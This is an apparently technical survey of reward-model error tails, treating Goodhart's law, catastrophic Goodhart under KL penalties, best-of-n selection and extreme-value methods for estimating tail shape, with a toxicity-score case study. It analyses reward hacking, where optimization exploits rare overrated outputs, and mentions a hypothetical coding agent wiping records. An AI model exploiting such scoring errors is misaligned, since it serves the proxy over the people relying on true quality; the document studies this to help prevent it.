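# Measuring whether reward-model errors are light-tailed or heavy-tailed

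## Reward-model error and why the shape of its tail matters

A reward model is trained to take a prompt and an output, usually text from a language model, and return a number meant to track how good the output is. Developers use this number as a proxy for a judgement that would be slow or expensive to obtain each time, such as whether a person would like the answer or whether it is right. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes proxies built from human annotations, labels from other AI systems, and programmatic verifiers, which are programs that check an output against a rule or a test. A grader is any automatic scorer of this sort, including a language model used as a judge.

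No reward model matches the intended judgement exactly. Errors on ordinary outputs do limited harm, but developers select, or train towards, the outputs with the highest scores. An output can score that highly because it is excellent, or because it is mediocre and badly overrated. Which is more common depends on how often very large errors occur compared with very high quality, which means it depends on the tails, or far ends, of the error and quality distributions. If large overratings are common enough, raising the score eventually stops improving the outputs or makes them worse. Researchers call this worsening overoptimization. It is an instance of Goodhart's law, which says that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure.

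### Two ways to optimize a score

The simplest method, best-of-n, does not change the language model. A developer samples n outputs for the same prompt, scores them all and keeps the highest-scoring one. Even a modest n can select an output with an unusually high score. At n = 64, the chance that the chosen output scores in the top 1% of what the model would produce for that prompt is 1 − 0.99⁶⁴, or about 47%.

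Reinforcement learning changes the model itself, so that high-scoring outputs become more probable. Developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the starting model. If π₀ is the starting model and π the trained one, training aims to maximize

E[U] − β · KL(π‖π₀),

where U is the score and β sets the strength of the penalty. The KL divergence is the average, over outputs of π, of the logarithm of π's probability for the output divided by π₀'s. With natural logarithms its unit is the nat. It is zero when the two models behave identically. The penalty is there to keep the model among outputs like those on which the reward model was trained, where its errors should be small.

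The exact solution of this problem multiplies each output's starting probability by exp(U/β) and rescales the results to sum to one. Penalized training therefore depends on the size of the scores, while best-of-n uses only their order and would select the same output if every score were replaced by its exponential.

### Score, quality and error

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, wrote the score as a sum,

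U = V + X,

where V is the true quality of the output and X is the error. On its own the equation assumes nothing, since it merely defines X as the score minus the quality. It does require that both be on one scale, and it requires some reference for V, such as human ratings, a stronger "gold" reward model treated as the truth, or a check of the final answer. The assumptions enter with the distributions of V and X, and above all with whether the two are independent.

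These distributions describe the outputs that the starting model produces. The tail of a reward model's error depends on the text being scored. The same reward model can have a light tail on one language model's outputs and a heavier one on random text.

### Light, heavy and bounded tails

The upper tail of X is light if the chance that X exceeds x falls at least exponentially fast, so that P(X > x) ≤ C·exp(−cx) for some positive constants C and c. The normal distribution is the usual example. A standard normal variable exceeds 10 with probability about 8 × 10⁻²⁴.

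Kwa and colleagues define a tail as heavy if it falls more slowly than any exponential, meaning that exp(tx)·P(X > x) grows without limit for every positive t. Student's t-distribution with 3 degrees of freedom looks much like a normal distribution near its center, but it has a heavy tail. For large x, its chance of exceeding x falls like 1/x³, so doubling the threshold divides the probability by only about eight. A draw exceeds 10 about once in 940 times.

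A bounded tail stops at a finite limit, as with the uniform distribution between 0 and 1, and is always light.

Statisticians summarize these cases with a shape parameter, ξ. For power-law tails, ξ is positive and equals 1/α, where α, the tail index, is the exponent of the power law. The Student-t distribution above has α = 3, so ξ = 1/3. A negative ξ means the distribution has a finite upper limit. Tails that are roughly exponential or lighter have ξ = 0, but so does the log-normal distribution, whose tail is heavier than any exponential and lighter than any power law.

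Strictly speaking, a reward model's scores can't be heavy-tailed when the language model has a limited context length, because there are only finitely many sequences of tokens (word fragments) and one of them has the largest score. Kwa and colleagues put the number of possible sequences in their setting above 10²⁰⁰⁰, which makes this limit irrelevant in practice. They call a distribution effectively heavy-tailed if it takes sufficiently large values and a heavy-tailed law models it well over the range it covers. In practice, it matters whether such a law fits over the range that optimization reaches.

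*Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) uses "heavy" in a different sense. It rescales scores to lie between 0 and 1 and calls the tail "heavy" when many outputs score close to the maximum. This sense has little to do with rare extreme values.

### The same score under two kinds of error

A small calculation shows how much turns on the tail. Let quality V follow a standard normal distribution, and let the error X be independent of it and also standard normal. Given a total score of t, the probability density of V at v is proportional to

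exp(−v²/2) · exp(−(t − v)²/2), which is proportional to exp(−(v − t/2)²).

This is a normal density centred on t/2, so the expected quality at score t is t/2. For example, the expected quality at a score of 10 is 5.

Now let the error follow the Student-t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, whose density f(x) is proportional to (1 + x²/3)⁻². The logarithm of this density falls at the rate 4x/(3 + x²), which is close to 4/x when x is large. For a large score t and a quality v of ordinary size, then,

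f(t − v) ≈ f(t) · (1 + 4v/t).

The expected quality is the average of V after weighting by this factor. Since V has mean 0 and variance 1,

E[V | U = t] ≈ E[V(1 + 4V/t)] / E[1 + 4V/t] = 4/t.

A score of 10 now signals a quality of about 0.4, and a score of 20 signals about half that.

This Student-t distribution has variance 3, so the second reward model is noisier as well as heavier-tailed. To separate the two effects, the table includes a normal error with the same variance, for which the expected quality is t/4.

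| Score t | Expected quality, normal error (variance 1) | Expected quality, normal error (variance 3) | Expected quality, Student-t error (variance 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 1.25 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 2.5 | 0.4 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 5.0 | 0.2 |

Of the two reward models with equal variance, the heavy-tailed one predicts quality better at a score of 2 or 3. Its scores are accurate most of the time, and its variance matches the other model's only because it makes rare, enormous errors. Under the heavy-tailed model, expected quality peaks near a score of 3 and declines at higher scores. Someone who tested both models on ordinary outputs could reasonably prefer the heavy-tailed one, even though it fails under optimization.

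The reason is that the shape of the error's tail determines the most probable explanation of an extreme score. If quality and error are both standard normal, a score of 10 most probably comes from 5 of each, because a single value of 10 is far less likely than two values of 5. If the error instead follows a Student-t distribution, an error of about 10 with ordinary quality is much more probable than any even split. *Bayesian heavy-tailed models and conflict resolution* (O'Hagan and Pericchi, 2012) reviews fifty years of results on this effect in Bayesian models where two sources of information disagree. Normal models typically produce a compromise between the sources. In heavy-tailed models, the estimate typically follows one source as the conflict grows, and the other, which in this case is the score, is wholly or partly disregarded.

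A score of 10 is also easier to find when the reward model's error is Student-t than when it is standard normal. In best-of-1000 sampling with standard normal error, the top score averages about 4.6, and the output with that score has an expected quality of about 2.3. With Student-t error, the top score is typically above 10, but the expected quality is only about 0.35.

### What a KL penalty can and cannot prevent

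Kwa and colleagues asked whether the KL penalty protects against errors of this kind. Their first theorem shows that, for any heavy-tailed distribution with a finite mean, another distribution can have an arbitrarily high mean while its KL divergence from the original is arbitrarily small.

The proof constructs a new distribution by raising the total probability above a high threshold t to c/t, for some constant c. The mean rises by roughly c or more, because a share c/t of the outputs now has values above t. The KL divergence from the original distribution is about (c/t) times the logarithm of the factor by which the probability above t increased. A heavy tail keeps that logarithm small compared with t, so the divergence approaches zero as t increases.

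If scores follow the Student-t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, a score above 10,000 has a starting probability of about 1.1 × 10⁻¹². Raising this probability to one in a thousand lifts the average score from 0 to about 15 and requires a KL divergence of about 0.02 nats from the starting distribution. If the scores were standard normal, lifting the average to 15 would require at least 112 nats.

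Kwa and colleagues then extended the result to language models. A language model generates text one token at a time and the score depends only on the finished text, so a model can produce any reweighting of finished texts. If the scores are heavy-tailed under the starting model and true quality is light-tailed, some trained models have an arbitrarily high average score, almost no KL divergence from the starting model, and an average quality no better than at the start. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. In the example above, the trained model behaves as before in 999 cases out of 1,000. If the scores are light-tailed and the KL divergence is limited, the average score can rise only by a limited amount, which shrinks to zero as the divergence does.

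The result doesn't require quality and error to be independent, but it shows only that such models exist, and training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think the score and the divergence would more likely both keep growing, which leaves room for quality to grow too. They consider the bad outcome more likely when developers hold the divergence near a fixed value, because a model that already earns a huge score from rare extreme outputs gains more by making those outputs more extreme than by keeping the rest good.

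Their favourable results need stronger assumptions. If quality and error are independent and both light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, then the average quality of the optimally trained model grows without bound as the penalty weakens. Kwa and colleagues also studied a cruder form of optimization, which accepts any output scoring above a threshold t. Here too they assumed independence:

- If the error is heavy-tailed (in a slightly stricter sense than above) and the tail of quality is sufficiently lighter, the average quality of the accepted outputs returns to the starting average as t grows.
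- If the tail of the error falls faster than every exponential, and quality has a finite mean and no upper limit, the average quality of the accepted outputs grows without bound.

Errors with an exactly exponential tail satisfy neither condition.

### Bounded quality and the case in between

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) works out several special cases of the same sum. When quality is uniform between 0 and 1 and error is exponential, expected quality rises with the selection threshold up to a point and then stays exactly constant. If the error instead follows a power law, expected quality rises, then drops sharply and ends at the average of unselected outputs. When quality and error both follow power laws, the outcome depends on which has the heavier tail.

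In the power-law case, selecting by a proxy can fail even when the proxy correlates strongly with quality. El-Mhamdi and Hoang found that failure can start once the selected fraction is about as small as the ratio of the error's standard deviation to the quality's. With a correlation of 0.99, this means selecting less than the top 14%. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995.

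*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) generalizes such cases in a theorem for quality that lies between fixed limits, as when an answer is either right or wrong. The theorem assumes that the error is independent of quality. The outcome depends on one number, λ, the rate at which the logarithm of the error's density falls far out in the tail. The larger λ is, the more each further unit of error reduces the density.

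| Error distribution | Rate λ far out in the tail | Expected quality at extreme scores |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Grows without limit | Approaches the best possible quality |
| Laplace (an exponential tail on each side) with scale b | Settles at 1/b | Levels off between the average and the best |
| Student-t, Pareto, log-normal | Falls to zero | Returns to the average |

When answers are either right or wrong, the log-odds of a correct answer at the Laplace plateau equal the starting log-odds plus 1/b. If the model answers 30% of questions correctly and b is 0.5, the highest-scored answers are correct about 76% of the time, and sampling more answers does not raise that figure.

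For the power-law case, Gui and colleagues also derived how fast expected quality returns to the average. When the error has ν degrees of freedom, expected quality at score s exceeds the average by about (ν + 1)/s times the variance of quality, which agrees with the 4/t in the worked example. If some value of n beats a random choice, there is a best finite n, and the advantage eventually shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/ν), up to slowly changing factors. At n = 512, n^(−1/ν) is about 0.08 for ν = 2.5 and 0.81 for ν = 30. An error with 30 degrees of freedom belongs in the last row of the table, but in any practical use of best-of-n it would look normally distributed.

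### Why best-of-n is less exposed than penalized training

Best-of-n sampling can multiply the probability of any one output by at most n, the number of outputs drawn. The KL penalty lacks this safeguard, so the construction with the Student-t scores could multiply the probability of the rare region by about 900 million while barely increasing the KL divergence.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, made the comparison precise for scores with sub-Weibull tails, meaning that the chance a score exceeds t in absolute value is at most 2·exp(−(t/K)^θ) for some constant K. A θ of 2 corresponds to a normal tail and a θ of 1 to an exponential tail, while values below 1 allow tails that are heavy in the sense defined above. Under a technical assumption about how outputs relate to their scores, Zhang and colleagues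 proved that best-of-n raises the average score by at most a multiple of (log n)^(1/θ). At n = 1,000, this expression is about 2.6 for θ = 2 and about 48 for θ = 1/2. Both values are finite, whereas with a truly heavy tail a KL limit places no ceiling on the average score.

The bound does not cover the Student-t example, where the top score grows roughly like the cube root of n, because power-law tails are not sub-Weibull for any θ. It also limits only the proxy score and does not guarantee quality. Gui and colleagues' theorem still applies, so if the error is heavy-tailed and independent of a bounded quality, the quality of the best-of-n winner returns to the average as n grows.

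### When error depends on quality

Nearly all the reassuring results for light tails assume that the error is independent of quality, and Kwa and colleagues concede that this seems false in practice. They also give a simple example in which dependence breaks the conclusion. Quality is standard normal, and the error is normal with mean 0 and variance 4 when quality lies between −1 and 1, and exactly zero otherwise. The reward model is then unbiased at every level of quality, and its errors are light-tailed. But only outputs with quality between −1 and 1 can be overrated, so these fill the top of the ranking. As the threshold rises, the average quality of the outputs above it approaches 1, whereas with independent normal errors it would grow without bound. Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, but it is 1 because, among the outputs that can be overrated, those with quality near 1 need the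 smallest error to reach a high score and so come to dominate.

Gui and colleagues proved a general version for bounded quality. If the error is normally distributed but its spread depends on quality, extreme scores most likely come from outputs at the quality level with the largest spread. If the spread is largest for bad outputs, best-of-n with large n does worse than choosing at random. Spread matters more than quality at extreme scores because it changes the log-likelihood of a score s in proportion to s², while quality changes it only in proportion to s.

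Correlation between quality and error can do similar damage. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) studies jointly normal quality and error with variances a and b and covariance c. For scores above a high threshold m, expected quality is about m·(a + c)/(a + b + 2c). The paper assumes that quality varies more than error, which keeps the coefficient of m positive, so expected quality rises with the threshold. Without that assumption, the coefficient can be negative. With a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, it is −0.25, so higher scores mean worse outputs on average even though quality and error are both normal.

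When error and quality are dependent, a heavier error tail is not always worse. Majka and El-Mhamdi constructed a case with exponentially distributed quality and power-law error in which large errors occur with low quality. Optimizing the score drives quality to its minimum, and does so faster when the error tail is lighter. In an earlier example by El-Mhamdi and Hoang, the error tail is heaviest for the worst outputs, and expected quality falls without limit. Both constructions are artificial, but they show that one cannot infer the level of danger from a tail index alone.

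### Three different measurements

Studies of reward-model tails measure different quantities, and a result about one of them often passes for a result about another.

| Quantity | What measuring it requires | What it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Tail of the scores, U | Outputs and the reward model | Whether a small KL divergence can buy a very high score |
| Tail of the errors, X | Outputs with a reference for quality on the same scale | Which theoretical regime applies, if error and quality are independent |
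| True quality at extreme scores, E[V given U] | A quality reference for the highest-scored outputs | Whether stronger selection helps or harms |

Scores are by far the cheapest to collect. Kwa and colleagues, for instance, fitted tails to scores, treating a light score tail as a strong indication of light-tailed error. The inference is often sound. An error above x requires either a score above x/2 or a quality below −x/2, so

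P(X > x) ≤ P(U > x/2) + P(V < −x/2).

If the upper tail of the scores and the lower tail of quality are both light, the upper tail of the errors must be light too, whether or not quality and error are independent. The simplest case is right-or-wrong answers, where quality is 0 or 1, so score and error never differ by more than 1 and their tails have the same shape. If quality and error are independent, a light upper tail in the scores is enough by itself, because the score is the sum of the two and a heavy-tailed error would make its tail heavy too.

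The inference from light-tailed scores to light-tailed errors fails when a few outputs are catastrophically bad and the reward model gives them ordinary scores. For example, a coding agent might nearly always write acceptable programs but very rarely write one that wipes a company's records. If the reward model scores the destructive program like the others, the scores look light-tailed, but the errors have a heavy upper tail that mirrors the heavy lower tail of quality. Kwa and colleagues consider it unusual for light-tailed scores to hide heavy tails in both quality and error, and they do not expect it in practice. El-Mhamdi and Hoang think something similar may well happen once a system acts in a complex environment and changes it, though they call their discussion speculative. Which view is right depends on how bad the worst outputs can be, and that cannot be determined from the scores.

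A heavy tail in the scores is also ambiguous, because it may come from quality rather than error. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent whose reward is profit. Financial returns are heavy-tailed, so extreme scores can reflect real quality, and clipping them would remove the agent's incentive to account for huge gains and losses.

The shape of a tail also depends on the scale of the scores. Exponentiating normally distributed scores makes them log-normal and therefore heavy-tailed, and the error changes too if quality stays on its original scale. Penalized training would behave very differently on the new scores, but best-of-n would pick the same outputs because their ranking is unchanged. For this reason Gui and colleagues work with ranks. Their calibration curve Q(u) gives the average true quality of outputs at score quantile u for their prompt, so Q(0.99) is the average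 quality at the 99th percentile. The expected quality of the best-of-n winner is the integral of Q(u)·n·u^(n−1) from 0 to 1, a weighted average that puts more weight on the highest quantiles as n grows. If the curve never falls, increasing n never lowers expected quality, whatever the tail index of the scores.

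## Estimating tail shape from a sample of scores

The methods for classifying the tail of a sample of scores come from extreme value theory, which hydrologists and insurers use to study floods and large claims. These methods use only the highest values in the sample, so they are sensitive to choices that would hardly affect an average, such as where the tail is taken to begin or what units the scores are in.

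### Probability plots

A probability plot, or Q–Q plot, compares the scores with the values that a chosen distribution would produce. For a normal plot, a researcher sorts n scores from lowest to highest and plots the i-th against Φ⁻¹(i/(n + 1)), where Φ⁻¹ is the standard normal quantile function. Normal scores fall near a straight line whose slope is their standard deviation. If the upper tail is heavier than normal, the right end of the plot bends upwards.

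On a normal Q-Q plot of 30,000 scores, the highest score has a horizontal position of about 4. Its height is also about 4 if the scores are standard normal, but typically around 32 if they follow a Student-t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom.

An upward bend in a normal Q-Q plot shows only that the tail is heavier than a normal one, which can be true of a light tail, such as an exponential one. An exponential Q-Q plot tests the boundary between light and heavy tails directly. The researcher picks a threshold u, takes the k scores above it, and plots the i-th smallest excess over u against −log(1 − i/(k + 1)). Exponential excesses give a straight line. A curve that flattens to the right indicates a tail lighter than exponential, and one that keeps getting steeper indicates a heavy tail. Kwa and colleagues used both kinds of plot on reward scores, together with the Hill estimator described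 below.

Both plots are least reliable at the right end, where there are few points. If the excesses are exponential, the largest has a standard deviation of about 1.28 times the average excess, and collecting more data does not reduce it. One stray point at the top is therefore weak evidence of a heavy tail.

### The Hill estimator

If the scores follow a power law above a positive threshold u, then P(Y > y | Y > u) = (u/y)^α, and log(Y/u) has an exponential distribution with mean 1/α. The Hill estimator is the average of these logarithms over the k scores above the threshold:

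ξ̂ = (1/k) · Σ log(Yᵢ/u), with α̂ = 1/ξ̂.

Suppose the threshold is 4 and the scores above it are 10, 8, 6 and 5. The ratios to the threshold are 2.5, 2, 1.5 and 1.25, and their natural logarithms are 0.916, 0.693, 0.405 and 0.223. Their average is 0.56, so the estimated tail index is 1/0.56, or about 1.8. Four scores are far too few for a real estimate, but the calculation is the same for a larger sample.

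Every score above the threshold has a ratio greater than 1, so the logarithms and their average are all positive. The Hill estimator therefore gives a positive ξ for any data, including data with a light or bounded tail. The table shows the value the estimate approaches in very large samples from two known distributions.

| Scores used | Standard normal (true ξ = 0) | Student-t, 3 degrees of freedom (true ξ = 0.33) |
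|---|---|---|
| Top 5% | 0.21 | 0.41 |
| Top 1% | 0.13 | 0.36 |
| Top 0.1% | 0.08 | 0.34 |

An estimate of 0.13 corresponds to a power law with a tail index near 8, so you can't tell from it alone that the scores were normal. The trend is more informative, because the estimates level off for the Student-t scores but keep falling towards zero for the normal scores. Researchers check the trend with a Hill plot, which shows the estimate against the number of scores used, and where a plateau suggests a power law.

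A plateau in a Hill plot is hard to find in practice because the curve behaves much like a random walk and can be very rough (Belzile and Davison, 2026, *Choosing the Threshold in Extreme Value Analysis*). The absence of a plateau may mean a light tail or just a noisy sample, so a Hill plot alone cannot establish that a tail is light. A good power-law fit is not conclusive evidence of a heavy tail either, because heavy-tailed families can fit lighter-tailed data reasonably well if the exponent is large enough (*Assessing Risk Heterogeneity through Heavy-Tailed Frequency and Severity Mixtures*, 2025).

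### Reward scores have no natural zero

The Hill estimator depends on ratios, so multiplying every score by ten leaves the estimate unchanged. Adding a constant changes it, even though the gaps between the scores stay the same. If the scores in the example all rise by 100, the threshold becomes 104, the scores above it become 110, 108, 106 and 105, and the estimated tail index rises from 1.8 to about 33. If they all fall by 3 instead, the estimate drops to about 0.75, and a power law with that exponent has no finite mean.

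This matters because developers commonly train reward models on pairs of answers with the Bradley–Terry model, which sets the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B at

1/(1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))),

where r_A and r_B are the two scores. Only the difference enters the formula. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) draws the consequence that a single reward score has no probabilistic meaning of its own. Adding 100 to every score would leave all the predicted preferences as they were, so a Hill index computed on raw reward scores partly reflects an arbitrary constant.

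In theory, the effect of a shift disappears far enough into the tail. *A shift-optimized Hill-type estimator* (Rácz, Kertész and Eisler, 2009) shows that a shift of s changes a power-law tail at x by a relative amount of roughly αs/x. With α = 1.8 and a shift of 100, the change is still about 10% at a score of 1,800, and the sample in the example stops at 110. The paper's method also estimates the shift, choosing the value that makes the tail closest to a straight line on logarithmic axes. In simulated samples of 10,000 with true tail indices of 1.5, 2 and 2.5, it gave average estimates of 1.48, 1.97 and 2.46. These estimates varied more than the ordinary estimator's do when the zero is already right.

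### Fitting a generalized Pareto distribution

A more general method models the excess of each score over the threshold. For a wide range of distributions, the excesses over a high threshold approximately follow a generalized Pareto distribution:

P(Y − u > x | Y > u) ≈ (1 + ξx/σ)^(−1/ξ).

Here σ sets the scale and ξ the shape. When ξ is zero, the formula becomes exp(−x/σ), an exponential tail. When ξ is negative, the distribution ends at u − σ/ξ. Researchers usually fit both parameters by maximum likelihood, choosing the values that make the observed excesses most probable.

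This method has two advantages over Hill's for reward scores. The estimate of ξ can be positive, zero or negative, so it can indicate a light tail. The method also uses only the excesses over the threshold, so adding the same constant to every score and to the threshold does not change the estimate.

The generalized Pareto estimate is less precise than Hill's. In large samples its standard error is about (1 + ξ)/√k, compared with ξ/√k for Hill's, where ξ is the true tail shape and k is the number of scores above the threshold. With ξ = 1/3 and k = 100, these are 0.13 and 0.03. Hill's smaller error applies only if we already know that the tail is a power law and which score to treat as its zero.

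Scores with no upper limit can still give a negative estimate of ξ. Normal scores have a theoretical ξ of zero, but their tail approaches the exponential form extremely slowly. Belzile and Davison fitted the distribution to ten million normal values above each of three thresholds, the 90th, 95th and 99th percentiles, and got −0.12, −0.12 and −0.09. Normal scores should therefore produce an estimate near −0.1, and treating u − σ/ξ as the highest possible score would be a mistake.

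### Where the tail begins

All of these estimates need a threshold. Ordinary scores distort the fit if the threshold is too low, and the estimate is noisy if it is too high, because few scores remain. The standard checks rely on the fact that if a generalized Pareto distribution with shape ξ and scale σ holds above a threshold u, it also holds above any higher threshold v, with the same ξ and with scale σ + ξ(v − u). A researcher can therefore estimate ξ at a series of thresholds and compare the results. *A modeler's guide to extreme value software* (2022) describes the usual rule, which is to take the lowest threshold above which the estimates are roughly constant, allowing for their uncertainty. However, estimates at neighbouring thresholds share most of their data, so they can be similar even when all of them are wrong.

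Another check is to plot the mean excess, the average amount by which scores above a threshold exceed it, against the threshold. When ξ is below 1, the plot is a straight line with slope ξ/(1 − ξ). The line rises for a power law, stays level for an exponential tail and falls for a bounded one.

Belzile and Davison reviewed more than 40 procedures for choosing the threshold and found none entirely satisfactory. They compared most of them on 3,311 daily rainfall totals from summers in Padua. The methods based on the generalized Pareto distribution gave values of ξ between 0.07 and 0.24, and estimates of the rainfall expected once in a century between 108 mm and 125 mm. Those based on Hill's estimator or its relatives gave values of ξ between 0.20 and 0.51, and rainfall estimates between 48 mm and 348 mm. Belzile and Davison doubt that a "correct threshold" exists, because most distributions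 pass gradually from the bulk to the tail.

### Squashing scores into a fixed range

A linear change of units does not change the type of tail, but a nonlinear one can greatly change the estimate of ξ. *Accounting for choice of measurement scale in extreme value modeling* (Wadsworth, Tawn and Jonathan, 2010) estimated ξ at −0.12 for wave heights in North Sea storms, which suggests a finite maximum. For the squares of the same heights, which are proportional to the force on an offshore platform, the estimate was 0.11, which suggests a power-law tail with no maximum. Both 95% intervals excluded zero.

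Many graders produce a score s between 0 and 1 by applying the sigmoid function s = 1/(1 + e^(−ℓ)) to an internal score ℓ, called the logit. When s is small, it is close to e^ℓ, so the sigmoid stretches the tail as an exponential would. When s is near 1, 1 − s is close to e^(−ℓ), so scores bunch together just below 1.

Suppose the logits have a light upper tail, exponential with mean excess m. Where s is small, the chance that s exceeds y is then proportional to y^(−1/m), a power law with ξ = m. Near the ceiling, the chance that 1 − s is below y is proportional to y^(1/m), which gives ξ = −m. With m = 1, a researcher could report a ξ of 1 or −1 from the same logits, depending on the threshold.

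Tail shape should be estimated on the scale on which the score will be optimized. If developers use the logit as the reward in penalized training, the tail of the logit matters, whereas if they use the probability, no output can score above 1 and the score tail is bounded regardless of the logits' distribution. For a score s between 0 and 1, *Best-of-Tails* applies Hill's formula to 1/(1 − s), which measures how the scores concentrate near 1.

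### Pooling prompts with different spreads

Researchers often pool outputs from many prompts to get enough high scores. Preference pairs normally compare two answers to the same prompt, so training does not prevent a reward model from adding a different constant to each prompt's scores. *Poolwise* (2026) shows that these constants have no effect on best-of-n within a prompt but change which outputs survive when someone keeps the top fraction across prompts. Fitting a tail to the top 1% of pooled scores also selects across prompts, so the constants can change which outputs are included in the fit.

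Mixing values with different spreads can make a light tail look heavy. Klebanov and Volchenkova (2018), in *Outliers and The Ostensibly Heavy Tails*, simulated 5,000 values from a mixture of two normal distributions centred on zero. About 5% came from a distribution with standard deviation 1 and the rest from one with standard deviation 0.1. The histogram looked heavy-tailed although the tail was thin. About 56 of 5,000 values from such a mixture should lie more than five standard deviations from the mean, compared with 0.003 for a single normal distribution.

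Something similar could happen with reward scores. In *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search*, Li, Qian and Mou (2026) sampled 5,000 completions of each of two partial solutions to a competition mathematics problem, and found that the upper tail of the reward scores was close to normal for both. Their method lets the mean and spread differ between starting points. Suppose the scores for every prompt are normal with mean 0, but the standard deviation is 1 for 90% of prompts and 3 for the other 10%. The table compares the mean excess of the pooled scores with two simpler cases.

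| Threshold | One standard normal | Pooled prompts | Student-t, 3 degrees of freedom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 0.47 | 0.92 | 1.27 |
| Top 1% | 0.34 | 1.42 | 2.46 |
| Top 0.1% | 0.28 | 1.02 | 5.19 |

The mean excess of the pooled scores rises between the top 10% and the top 1%, as it would for a power law with ξ of about 0.17. It falls, showing that the tail is light, only at higher thresholds, where nearly all the remaining scores come from the widely spread prompts.

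If the spreads vary enough, the pooled tail can be truly heavy. *Heavy-Tailed Flow Matching via Random Clocks* (2026) describes how a mixture of normal distributions with randomly varying scales can have a heavy tail even though each component is light-tailed. The Student-t distribution is one such mixture.

A pooled plot of scores can look the same whether each prompt's scores are heavy-tailed or the tail comes only from differences in spread between prompts. The distinction makes a large difference under a KL penalty, because training changes the outputs but not the prompts. If a prompt's scores are normal with standard deviation s, a divergence of k nats can raise their average by at most s√(2k). Averaging over prompts, a mean divergence of d can raise the mean score by at most √(2d·E[s²]). If the pooled scores follow the Student-t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom only because the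 spreads differ, E[s²] is 3, and a divergence of 0.02 nats can raise the mean by at most 0.35. If every prompt has that Student-t distribution, the same divergence can raise the mean by 15, as in the earlier example.

One remedy is to fit each prompt's scores separately, but this takes many outputs per prompt. Another, which needs fewer outputs, is to subtract each prompt's mean score and divide by its standard deviation before pooling. *DARC* (2026) uses this step to make different reward models comparable. Standardizing can hide a heavy tail when there are few outputs per prompt, because the highest of n standardized values cannot exceed (n − 1)/√n, which is 3.75 for 16 outputs. It also doesn't help when the scores for a single prompt come from a mixture of distributions, for instance because incorrect answers have more variable scores than correct ones. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling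 in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) often found this difference in variability.

### A test of tail estimates on language-model outputs

Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, ran into several of these problems at once when trying to compare the tails of toxicity scores from four language models. Zhou had no reference for how toxic each text truly was, so could not separate scoring error from actual toxicity. The study therefore doesn't measure reward-model error, but it is relevant because researchers would apply the same estimation method to reward scores.

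The four models were the instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B and the 12-billion-parameter Mistral-Nemo. Each wrote one continuation for each of 30,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of text openings that can lead to offensive continuations. The Detoxify classifier then estimated the probability that each continuation was toxic. Zhou wanted to know whether two models with the same average toxicity and equally bad worst cases could still differ in ξ.

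Before the main runs, Zhou fixed five checks that a pair of models had to pass:

- **Equal averages.** The 95% confidence interval for the difference in mean score lies within ±0.10, on the logit scale.
- **Equal worst cases.** The interval for the difference in the average of the top tenth of scores lies within ±0.20.
- **Sample size.** Each model has at least 500 scores above the threshold.
- **Fit.** An Anderson–Darling test, which compares the observed and fitted distributions with extra weight on the extremes, does not reject the generalized Pareto distribution at the 5% level.
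- **Stability.** The estimate of ξ moves by less than 0.05 when the threshold shifts by two percentile points in either direction.

A pair that passed would count as different only if its 95% intervals for ξ did not overlap and its two estimates differed by more than 0.10.

The sample-size requirement follows from the standard error. Let Δξ be the true gap between two models and ξ̄ their approximate common shape. To detect the gap with 80% probability in a two-sided test at the 5% level, the number of scores above the threshold for each model must be at least

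2 · (1.96 + 0.84)² · (1 + ξ̄)² / (Δξ)².

| Gap in ξ to detect | Scores above the threshold, per model | Prompts needed if the threshold is the 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 6,280 | 125,600 |
| 0.07 | 3,204 | 64,080 |
| 0.10 | 1,570 | 31,400 |
| 0.20 | 393 | 7,860 |

These figures assume ξ̄ is zero. If it were 0.9, detecting a gap of 0.10 would take about 5,700 scores above the threshold. Zhou's pass rule is also stricter than the test behind the formula. In simulations with 1,500 scores above the threshold, the rule detected a true gap of 0.15 about 90% of the time, but a gap of exactly 0.10 less than half the time.

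In a smaller pilot, Zhou ran Qwen on 2,000 prompts, with and without random noise added to the model's internal representation of the input. Setting the threshold at the 95th percentile left 100 scores per condition. The estimate of ξ was 0.69 without noise and 0.97 with a moderate amount, and both fits passed the Anderson–Darling test. With 100 scores per condition and ξ around 0.8, the standard error of the difference is about 0.26, so a gap of 0.28 could easily arise by chance. With 30,000 prompts, the estimates were 0.907 and 0.916, a gap of 0.009.

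Both larger estimates indicate a very heavy tail, and all four models gave similar results on the probability scale. Zhou then converted the probabilities back to logits and refitted.

| Model | ξ on probabilities, 95th percentile | ξ on logits, 99th percentile | 95% interval on logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.91 | −0.004 | −0.13 to 0.11 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.98 | −0.06 | −0.23 to 0.05 |
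| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.93 | −0.10 | −0.22 to −0.01 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 1.21 | −0.18 | −0.27 to −0.09 |

The Anderson–Darling test rejected three of the four fits to probabilities and none of the fits to logits. For Mistral-Nemo, raising the threshold on the probability scale from the 95th to the 99th percentile moved the shape estimate from 1.21 to −1.01, because 14% of the scores above the higher threshold were greater than 0.9.

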